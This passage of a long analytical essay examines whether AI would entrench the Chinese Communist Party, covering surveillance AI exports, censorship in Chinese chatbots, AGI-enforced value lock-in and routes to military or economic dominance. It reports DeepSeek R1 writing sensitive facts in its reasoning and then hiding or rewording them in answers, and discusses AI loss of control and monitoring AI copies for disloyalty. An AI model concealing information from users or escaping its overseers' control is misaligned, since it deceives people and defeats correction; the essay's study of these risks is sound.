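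The two countries had different customers. Among the world's 100 largest economies, this is how many deals the average country made with each seller:

| Average buyer | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strong democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracy or autocracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Part of the difference is that strong democracies are richer and buy more of most things. Compared with other advanced technology, American surveillance AI did not go disproportionately to autocracies, but Chinese surveillance AI still did. American companies may be reluctant to announce sales to dictators, but comparing China only with sellers other than the United States barely changed the results.

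Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. Their elections tended to become less free and fair at around the same time. The Chinese technology may have contributed to this, but a government that has decided to crack down is likely to both buy cameras and harass the opposition. The figures are better evidence that Chinese companies supply repressive governments than that those governments would have fallen without the technology.

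### What Chinese models won't say

The party also wants to control what people learn from AI. A Chinese national standard issued in 2025, which Ryan and colleagues describe, requires developers to drop any source of training data if more than 5% of its material is "illegal or undesirable". A model must refuse at least 95% of questions on forbidden topics, such as subversion, but fewer than 5% of harmless questions. A companion set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

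Tests show that the rules have an effect. Ryan and colleagues showed pictures of subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests to four Chinese models and two American ones, and asked each to explain the context. Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of censorship, and Google's Gemini showed the fewest. OpenAI's ChatGPT also held back on some pictures. Chinese models sometimes refused even when they ran on servers in the United States, so at least part of the censorship is in the models themselves. The researchers could not tell whether DeepSeek was censored or simply unable to explain the pictures, because its image model was too weak.

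DeepSeek's text model, R1, is a clearer case. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) asked R1 in Chinese about 646 politically sensitive topics, along with a baseline set of questions that didn't mention China. Sometimes the system returned only an error message. At other times R1 mentioned sensitive facts in its written reasoning, then dropped or reworded them in its answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's status and found both flat refusals and evasive answers. It also cites earlier research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its outputs.

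An evasive answer may be more useful to the party than a refusal, because users can tell from a refusal that there is something to hide. But these tests don't measure whether people believe what the models write, and Chinese citizens have long practice in reading official news skeptically.

### Would fear blind the party?

The best reason to doubt that AI would make the party secure may be that frightened people lie. Citizens hide what they think, and local officials hide bad news from Beijing. In a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could make this problem worse. A model trained on the records of a frightened society will learn what people pretend to think. When the ruler acts on the model's advice, people adapt by pretending a little more, and the model then learns from that behavior. In democracies,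 elections and a free press can interrupt this cycle at least some of the time.

Censorship can also distort what models learn. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained simple language models on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese version of Wikipedia. The two sets of models linked words such as "democracy" with noticeably different descriptions. A government that relied on models trained on censored text could be misled by its own propaganda.

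However, the party has ways around this. R1's reasoning suggests that a model can contain information that its public answers leave out, and the security services could use an uncensored version. The services could also rely less on what people say and more on where they go, whom they meet and what they buy, because behavior is harder to fake for years.

Errors also matter less to a government that doesn't mind hurting innocent people. Suppose a hypothetical system watches a billion adults, of whom 100,000 are organizing against the party. It catches 99% of the organizers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99,000 organizers and about ten million innocent people, so about 99% of those flagged would be innocent. A government that had to prove guilt in an independent court could hardly use such a list, but the party could use AI to watch everyone on it more closely at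 little cost.

Fear does more damage to the party's knowledge of whether its policies work. Beraja and colleagues mention the argument that news of local unrest helps Beijing learn what local officials conceal. If AI prevents the unrest, Beijing loses that signal, and a bad harvest or a banking crisis could get much worse before the leadership hears about it. Such mistakes could bring the party down or leave it in power and more dangerous, as Farrell, Newman and Wallace feared.

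### Could citizens' own AI weaken the party?

Amodei hopes that AI might work against dictators. He discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He wondered whether everyone in an authoritarian country could have an AI model that defended them from surveillance and that the government could not ban without losing power. In the most hopeful version, the technology would have a "dissolving effect on authoritarian structures". Amodei admitted that people once expected this of the internet and social media, and were wrong. He did not know whether it would work with AI, but thought it was worth trying.

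Patel was doubtful, saying that the internet had favored authoritarian countries more than people expected and that there were basic reasons AI might too. Amodei had also taken comfort from history, reasoning that AI might make dictatorship obsolete as industrialization had made feudalism obsolete. Patel asked why AI could not make democracy obsolete instead, and Amodei agreed that it could go either way.

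For now, Chinese rules weaken the hope that AI will help dissidents. An assistant that refuses to help plan a peaceful demonstration is of little use to them, and the 2025 standard also calls for companies to suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden prompts. Someone with a good computer could run an uncensored open-weight model at home, where the company that made it would not see their questions. That might help them write a leaflet or encrypt a message, but it would do little to protect them from surveillance by street cameras or through a friend's phone.

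Amodei wants to keep chips and data centers out of China, which would make it harder for citizens there to have private AI models, because those models need computing power too. Patel pressed him on what ordinary Chinese people would lose. Amodei answered that democracies could sell China the medicines that AI discovers without selling it the data centers. That would spread some of the benefits of AI but would not give anyone in China a private model.

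### How good does the party's AI have to be?

Patel made his most important point by asking Amodei to imagine a North Korea whose AI was much worse than everybody else's but still good enough to keep the regime in power. If that is possible, repression at home depends much more on reaching a certain level of capability than on who is ahead.

A rough calculation suggests that the level may be low for reading messages. If each of China's 1.4 billion people writes or says 5,000 words a day within reach of a device, that is about 7,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) per person. A small model with ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) needs about 20 billion operations to read one token, so reading everything would take about 2 × 10²³ operations a day. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 30% of its peak speed can do roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations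 a day, so the job would need fewer than 8,000 such chips. That is about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's data center in Horinger alone.

The real cost would be higher, because someone would have to collect the messages and turn speech into text, and video takes far more computing. A small model would also miss many jokes and code words, but the police could pass doubtful cases to a better model. None of this requires AGI. The surveillance AI that dozens of governments bought from China between 2008 and 2021 was far weaker than today's, and most of the buyers were far from the frontier of AI research.

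Replacing soldiers would be much harder. A machine that can arrest a crowd without human help needs good robotics as well as good AI, and the party would have to trust it with weapons. China has a strong base to build on. DJI, one of the world's largest drone makers, is Chinese, and police in the city of Jiujiang reported in 2024 that they had more than 560 drones. But those drones watch people, and officers still make the arrests. Automating arrests might need something close to AGI.

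Even so, an American lead would only delay the party in getting the AI it needs. If Chinese models stay about seven months behind American ones, the average gap that Epoch AI found, the delay would be about seven months. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem in his January essay, where he warns that even if several powers have AI and none can defeat the others, each could repress its own people and be very hard to overthrow. He also thinks this may be the default outcome inside China.

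This matters for the control premise, which compares two possible winners. If the party could use AI to entrench itself at home even after losing the race, much of the harm to people in China would happen whoever won. That harm, however terrible, would then be no reason to prefer one winner.

A lead would still matter if it was long or if the leader used it to change what happened inside China. Chip controls might keep the party's AI below the level it needs for several years, at least for drones. If citizens could get much better AI from abroad than their government had, they might learn to evade its surveillance. Amodei told Patel that he wanted democracies to have more leverage when countries negotiate the rules for a world with powerful AI, and those rules could include limits on repression. In his essay he raised a more drastic possibility, that nobody can accept autocracy once powerful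 AI exists. When Patel asked about it, Amodei said he had been exploring the view and did not necessarily endorse it, since a promise to overthrow every authoritarian government would lead those governments to act first.

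## Could AI make one regime's values permanent?

AGI could probably keep one regime's values in force for far longer than any dictatorship has lasted, if the regime could give its AI systems those values and prevent the values from changing. That might be enough within one country. To make its values permanent worldwide, the regime would also have to dominate its rivals or be so well defended that none of them could ever dislodge it.

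A ruling party can stay in power while its values change. The CCP has governed China since 1949, but its goals when it courted foreign investors in the 1980s were very different from its goals when it launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. Value lock-in would prevent such changes.

### What has ended dictatorships so far

AGI could weaken almost everything that has brought down or transformed past dictatorships:

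| Cause | Example | What AGI could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | Soviet Union, 1953 | Extend the ruler's life, or go on enforcing his wishes |
| A fight over the succession | China, 1976–78 | Enforce the ruler's choice of successor |
| A coup | Portugal, 1974 | Replace the soldiers who could mutiny |
| A popular revolt | Iran, 1979 | Find the organizers early and disperse crowds without human police |
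| Economic failure | Soviet Union, 1991 | Avoid bad plans and produce wealth without willing workers |
| Foreign defeat | Germany, 1945 | Help only if the country's defenses can stop its rivals' attacks |
| Loss of belief | Soviet officials in the 1980s | Replace the officials, so that their beliefs matter less |

Dictatorships usually survive the ruler's death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In *When Dictators Die*, they conclude that a death in office, unlike most changes of leader, rarely leads to a change of regime. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other exits, such as coups and civil wars. The comparison is a little unfair, because people who stage a coup often want to remove the regime. Good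 Authority, a political science website, also reports coups in 6% of cases in the year of a leader's death, against 32% after other exits. Frantz said in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) that even dictatorships built around one person survive that person's death about 80% of the time.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites a then unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Keeping a dictator alive might therefore prolong a regime less than one would expect.

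However, these figures are about rulers and regimes, not values. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) points out that when an autocrat falls, someone from the same ruling group often takes over. The new leader may govern quite differently, as the economist Bryan Caplan emphasized in his book chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008; extracts posted on Econlib, 2005). The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to free the economy. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan called China "amazingly lucky" to have got Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic.

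Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime can last only if it keeps finding successors who share its aims. As long as freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to the outside world, which may destroy their faith in the system, or fall behind. So he feared any technology that would solve the succession problem, as well as world government, which would leave no freer country to compare with. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, according to Econlib (2008). AGI could be such a technology, because a machine that holds the founder's values would not need a successor.

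### How AGI could hold values in place

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed technical argument. They argue that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, people could build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The founders would start by recording what they want. Writing is a poor way to do this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. An AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and would then be able to judge situations they never foresaw.

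The institution would then have to preserve that system exactly. Digital information makes this easy, because a machine can compare several copies and restore each bit to the value found in most of them. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping in a year. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about three in a million. With five it is one in 100 million, and each further pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of nearly 300. An AI model contains a huge number of bits, so it would need more than five copies, but not many more. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake or bomb could not destroy them all.

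Perfect storage does not guarantee stable values, though. An AI system that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns could change what it wants, as happens with people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- Reset working systems often to a version that the institution has tested thoroughly.
- Have copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more.
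- In a hard case, start up fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and compare their verdicts.
- Inspect the systems' internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could avoid the question. At the extreme, it could forbid new philosophy, or stop technological progress so that it never faced a situation its founders had not considered. This would be safe only if the regime had no rivals, since otherwise it could fall fatally behind them.

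The institution must also stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume here that it already has "uncontested military and economic dominance". It could then build enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber both people and disloyal AI systems, and assign one to watch each person if necessary. They quote a 2022 rental price of about $10 an hour for roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching everyone in China around the clock would have cost some $120 trillion a year, several times the country's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between six and 300 each decade, and they think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough. A dominant regime would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

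Dominance would also make alignment easier. A dominant regime could ban competing AI systems and make do with human-level ones, so it could spend years checking them. A government in a race would not have that time. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if a regime failed to align its systems, AI would probably end up ruling in its place, which would be a loss of control rather than the permanent rule of a party.

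They consider their arguments about storage and defense solid and are less sure about alignment and drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, barring an encounter with aliens. That stability would end, at the latest, when the universe ran out of usable energy. Their main doubt about a dominant regime's defenses is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is highly centralized. Whether such a system would last a thousand years or a trillion makes little difference to anyone worried about the CCP.

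Much less is known about how likely lock-in is than about whether it is possible. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long-run future, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, but not an estimate of how likely anyone is to lock in their values. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it describes as a highly simplified calculation. Both that figure and Caplan's 5% are little more than informed guesses.

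A regime could put itself on course for permanent rule well before it had AI capable of enforcing its values forever. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years. If it spends those years finding a way to stay for another 20, and those 20 finding a way to stay for 40, it may never lose power. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government might reach it without ever having decided to control the distant future.

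### One country or the whole world?

A single country could build institutions like these within its own borders. MacAskill argues that they would last indefinitely only if the country eventually dominated the world or could keep its share of power permanently. Otherwise, even if the regime's AI systems stayed loyal, a country with far better weapons might one day invade or demand changes to those systems as a condition of peace.

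A regime that dominated all its rivals would no longer face the danger of foreign defeat, or the freer countries that worried Caplan's totalitarians. The alternative is a stable division, in which several powers survive because defending territory is much easier than taking it. Such periods have always ended because somebody invented a better way to attack, but MacAskill thinks the defenders' advantage might become permanent once there were no major technologies left to invent. Countries could also sign treaties that AI systems enforced on both sides, provided each could check what the other's systems were built to do.

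A divided world could still be terrible. Amodei fears that each power would repress its own people, and he compares such a world to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the novel, three totalitarian superstates fight wars that none can win, and ordinary people have no free country to compare with their own.

If China alone were locked in, its people could still see that others lived differently, but that might not help them much. Caplan's dilemma depends on human officials who can lose their faith, and a regime that had replaced most of them with AI could survive even if the rest envied foreigners.

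In Finnveden and colleagues' definition, global value lock-in occurs when the range of values held by powerful actors narrows and none of them is at all likely to adopt values outside that range afterward. This could happen if one doctrine were imposed everywhere, or if several countries each had a different fixed doctrine. If the CCP survived but didn't dominate the world, its values would govern only its own share, and a Brazilian would have much less reason to fear them.

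### Why mind, if the values might be good?

Aschenbrenner does not know which values are right, so he wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes. His objection to lock-in would therefore hold even if the CCP's values were fairly good. In Situational Awareness, he quotes "time has upset many fighting faiths", a line from Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 opinion defending free speech.

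Suppose a society is making one serious moral mistake, and each generation has a 10% chance of correcting it. The chance that it is corrected within 20 generations is 88%. If the society's founders lock in their values, that chance is zero, even if the rest of their values are admirable.

Lock-in by a democracy is open to the same objection. The US Constitution, written in 1787, prohibited Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any amendment to that clause until then. MacAskill compares an AI-enforced constitution to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison, a lifelong slaveholder, and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what they meant. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone who held superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition and impose a grand plan, but he hopes Americans will follow the wisdom of their founders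 instead.

A democracy could try to lock in only its means of correcting mistakes, such as elections and free speech. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all but a few approved kinds of change, such as those made through voting and moral reflection. The CCP could not do the same without giving up its monopoly on power, so by this argument a locked-in democracy is less worrying. But someone would still have to decide who gets to vote. MacAskill thinks most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. If those systems could vote, a government could win every election by building enough of them to support it.

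Leaving values open to change is risky too, because a society that can correct its mistakes can also abandon its best ideas. MacAskill points out that a liberal might think it reckless not to lock in liberal values if fascists could one day take over. A fascist could reason the same way about liberals. So people on any side with ordinary motives might lock in their values to stop someone else from locking in theirs first.

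### Could a locked-in regime still change?

In the past, successors have often changed a doctrine while claiming to follow it. Deng left Mao's portrait over Tiananmen Square and called his market reforms "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Whether AI would prevent a similar change depends on what the party's AI systems were built to obey. If they obeyed whoever was general secretary, each new leader could change course, and the struggle for the job would probably be fiercer because the winner would control an army that could not mutiny. To prevent such a change, the systems would have to enforce the doctrine even against the party's leader. Few rulers would want to build that, because it would bind them as well as their successors.

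A ruler could keep his values in place by leaving copies of himself in charge. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Without something like this, AI would be more likely to entrench the party than to make its values permanent.

The CCP has also changed a great deal since 1976. It gave up class struggle for economic growth and let private business flourish, and hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty. This is good evidence that one-party rule doesn't by itself lock in a regime's values. But the change came after Mao died, his closest allies lost the succession fight and his economic policies had failed, at a time when Japan and Hong Kong were visibly richer. AGI could weaken all of these pressures, so the party's past flexibility is a poor guide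 to what it would do without them. Not all the changes have been toward freedom, either. In 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, which Deng's generation had introduced to prevent another Mao.

A more hopeful possibility is that a secure regime would relax. Much repression comes from fear, and a party that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to arrest people for jokes or protests. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if loyal AI systems did all the essential work, a regime would also have little or no need to control what people read. There is some precedent in Taiwan, where the ruling Kuomintang lifted martial law in 1987, while it was still strong, and won the first direct presidential election in 1996. But the Kuomintang faced a growing opposition and depended on American support, and a regime with AGI might not have to worry about either.

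Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* gives a reason to doubt that a regime would become much less repressive once it felt secure. He argues that governments such as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's, under which more than 100 million civilians died, needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used it mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A regime with that ambition would not stop just because it felt safe. Today's CCP is much less ambitious than Mao's in this respect, and has let most Chinese people get on with their private lives. But in Xinjiang it has tried to change people's religion and loyalties as well as prevent violence. A secure CCP therefore seems fairly likely to relax its control over people who already accept the party, but much less likely to do so for minorities whose identity it wants to change.

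Even a relaxed regime could become permanent. People might be free to travel, complain and read whatever they liked, yet have no way to change who ruled them. MacAskill suggests that a dictator might eventually not need surveillance, because the population would consist of beings designed to approve of the regime. Life there might be pleasant, but nobody would be left who wanted to correct the regime's mistakes.

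A superintelligence might also interpret the party's doctrine in ways that no official expected. The party's constitution honors Marx, Mao, Deng and Xi together, although they disagreed about a great deal, including whether China should have capitalists. Marxists traditionally expected the state to eventually wither away, and an AI system that took this seriously might decide that the party should go too. The founders could reduce the danger by training the system on their own judgments about difficult cases as well as on the texts, and by keeping it at roughly human level. Both precautions would be harder in a race, where rivals might be building something smarter. If the system removed the party against its leaders' wishes, that would be a loss of control, even if the system was following Marxist doctrine.

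## Could a lead in AI let Beijing coerce other countries?

A large lead in AI would probably let Beijing coerce many countries that lack nuclear weapons. It is much less clear that any lead would let it dictate to the United States. The CCP would also have to want to use this power. It very likely would want to use it against Taiwan and its critics abroad, but scholars disagree about whether it wants much more than that.

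### How a lead could become military dominance

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes how a lead in AI could bring dominance through weapons research. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, working day and night. They might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night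 and in dust storms.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI packs a century of progress into ten years, each year of lead is worth ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage. The average American lead today, seven months, would be worth about six years. But he thinks even months might be enough if an intelligence explosion took one side from roughly human-level AI to something far smarter in that time. That side might then win by hacking its rival's forces or by using drones to threaten the life of every opposing leader.

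The coalition in the Gulf War had already built its weapons and trained with them for years, while a country that led in AI would still have to turn designs into factories, weapons and working units. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi mistakes also mattered, because badly prepared troops were easy targets for the coalition's better weapons. The coalition's superiority did not coerce Saddam Hussein, who ignored an ultimatum to leave Kuwait and fought. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and two countries might each expect to win because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

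### Would nuclear weapons still deter an attack?

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could cross a border undetected and sabotage an enemy's nuclear weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. The research group LawAI is unsure whether AI could make this possible, but says a country able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons could soon be the only nuclear power left, free to demand tribute or annex large parts of the world.

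In his January essay, Amodei says that a country without powerful AI fighting one that had it would be like mice at war with humans. But he too is unsure about nuclear weapons, and claims only that nobody can be confident they would still deter an attack. He suggests that AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also take over others using only AI surveillance and propaganda, without ever doing anything that clearly justified a nuclear response. He allows that none of this may be feasible, but considers the stakes too high to take the risk. That is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that deterrence will fail.

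The political scientist James Fearon makes a detailed case that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not persuaded the Kim family to give theirs up. To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed essentially all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense.

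Fearon's main objection to the first strike is that thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, in an operation nobody could test. If an enemy has 200 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all 200 only 13% of the time. Even at 99.9% each, at least one weapon survives nearly one time in five.

The enemy could also respond by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or moving its submarines into its own large lakes. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. Fearon thinks AGI could reliably overcome all these responses only if it gave one side something close to mind control.

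Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That is fair, but if we can't tell what superintelligence could do, we also can't be confident that it would give its owner a decisive advantage. Fearon's argument seems strong about AGI that merely matches capable humans, especially for the United States, which has nuclear missiles on more than a dozen submarines. Its main weakness is that countermeasures can take years to build, so a country that fell behind within a few months might not have them in time.

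### Could the leader stay far enough ahead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a country with very advanced AI might overwhelm one with only today's AI, but they doubt that anyone would get that far ahead. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels, in which a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

A country that falls behind can catch up by training its models on the leader's outputs, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier, or by stealing the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a major state. As a last resort, the country can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. Military strength may also depend on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, in which case slow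 progress in robotics would delay any advantage from better software.

These doubts lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 in the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the race. That is the same as the payoff for mutual restraint, so a power that expects its rival to hold back no longer gains by racing. But a power that expects its rival to race is still better off racing.

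Amodei worries that catching up with the leader in AI could become impossible. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader might keep pulling away, and he thinks other countries could defend themselves only with AI of similar power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would make it more likely that humans would lose control of AI, in which case no government would have the advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that Beijing would dominate the world, but a loss of control would still put other countries in danger.

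Many of China's best models are open-weight, so for now a rival would often not need to steal them. Beijing could easily end these open releases if it took the lead.

### The slower route through industry

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson notes that economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, one that begins eight times as large stays eight times as large. AGI and robots could change this, because a country could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would then produce more output. The growth rate would rise as the economy grew.

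In Davidson's simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. Output after time t is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of the world's output and another with 40%. The larger bloc has 86% of the total once it has grown tenfold and 98% once it has grown a hundredfold.

The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. China has roughly 17%, and its share would rise to about 62% if its economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. But the United States and its allies already have more than half, so China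 would have to overtake the whole group or break it up.

The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which Davidson considers the most serious obstacle. China and Japan grew quickly in the 20th century partly by adopting what others had invented. To keep other countries from catching up the same way, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, even though most of the factories and workers that AI could make more productive are in other countries. The CCP might find it easier to impose such limits because it has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones, but China also relies heavily on exports.

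A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought the obstacle would shrink because, once AI systems had replaced human researchers, no people would be left to leak secrets or work as spies. The commenter thought a lead of years would definitely be enough, and a lead of months might be, provided other countries did not attack or impose a strict embargo.

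Davidson calls his conclusions tentative, and most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, simulated two competing economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs technology spread and the follower caught up, but in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This sometimes happened without an intelligence explosion, because the leader learned from using AI widely or reinvested its profits in hardware. The follower had a much better chance of preventing this if it acted while the gap was small. Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers and that its owners stay in control. The simulations therefore show that lasting dominance is possible, but not how likely it is.

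Even if China produced 90% of the world's output, Beijing might not be able to coerce a nuclear power. Fearon argues that a country with secure nuclear weapons no longer needs a large economy to defend itself, so China's industrial dominance would threaten Indonesia, which has no nuclear weapons, more than France.

| Route | Lead needed | How long it has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Better weapons (Aschenbrenner) | One to three years | Until the leader has built and deployed them |
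| Hacking or small drone attacks after an intelligence explosion (Aschenbrenner) | Perhaps months | Until the rival's forces no longer work |
| Escaping nuclear deterrence (Fearon) | Enough to destroy or stop essentially every weapon | Longer than the rival needs to build countermeasures |
| Outgrowing the world (Davidson) | More than half of world output | Until rivals are economically insignificant, with technology kept from them throughout |

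China would have to overtake the United States before it could begin any of these.

### Coercion without dominance

Beijing already puts economic pressure on smaller countries. After a Norwegian committee gave the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon. To restore relations, Norway promised in 2016 not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. Australia held out better when China blocked or taxed its barley, wine and coal in 2020. Its exporters found other buyers for much of what they sold, and Beijing eventually lifted the restrictions.

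Ketian Zhang, a political scientist who wrote a book on Chinese coercion, argues in *Response to Dylan M.H. Loh's Review of China's Gambit* that Beijing's key security decisions are largely rational and calculating. If that is right, China will probably coerce more when coercion does it less harm or works better. A lead in AI could have that effect. Australia was able to sell its barley elsewhere when China imposed tariffs on it, but a country whose banks, hospitals and power grid all ran on Chinese AI would find it much harder to cope with being cut off.

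But this kind of power depends on having no good competitors. If American AI were nearly as good, the country could switch, although switching might take years.

### What does Beijing want abroad?

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, challenge the common view that China wants to replace the United States as the world's leading power. They studied 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. According to the abstract, reprinted by Pekingnology, they analyzed three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They conclude that China is a status quo power that worries mostly about the stability of its own regime, and that its aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited" and concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations.

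Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Long Game* (2021). He also relied on party documents and leaders' speeches, but saw in them a long-term strategy to displace the United States. In his account, China spent the two decades after 1989 quietly weakening American influence over it. After the 2008 financial crisis it began building its own order in Asia, and from about 2016 it extended its ambitions worldwide. Each change came when party leaders revised their view of how strong the United States was.

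The journal that published Kang and colleagues' article later printed four letters about it and a reply, collected as Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), *Correspondence*. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting how often a term appears can miss important evidence, since Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. Another passage in the letters points out that China has acted more often and taken more risks as it has grown stronger, even if its goals have not changed, and criticizes the article for largely ignoring China's open clashes with its neighbors. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, however, calls the article a "much-needed challenge" to the consensus.

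Public statements are a reasonable guide to what the party wants its officials to care about, and a plan for world domination would probably leave some trace in 12,000 articles. But Beijing also benefits from seeming satisfied with the world as it is. According to Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor*, Beijing presents itself as a predictable, status quo power in order to divide the United States from its allies. China's actions are better evidence than its statements, and they more clearly fit a state that presses its existing claims hard than one that wants to run the world.

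### Taiwan and critics abroad

Even a Chinese government that cared only about its borders and sovereignty could invade Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people that Beijing regards as Chinese territory. A 2005 Chinese law allows "non-peaceful means" to prevent Taiwan's permanent separation. In 2022, China's ambassador to France said the Taiwanese would need reeducation after unification.

Taiwan is also where a moderate lead in AI could matter most. It has no nuclear weapons, and the United States might not risk a nuclear war to defend it. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win, even with a weaker army. China may well care more about Taiwan than the United States does. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack, though the United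 States could protect many of its missiles by dispersing them among submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. China would not need a decisive strategic advantage for this, and nuclear deterrence between the two powers could remain intact.

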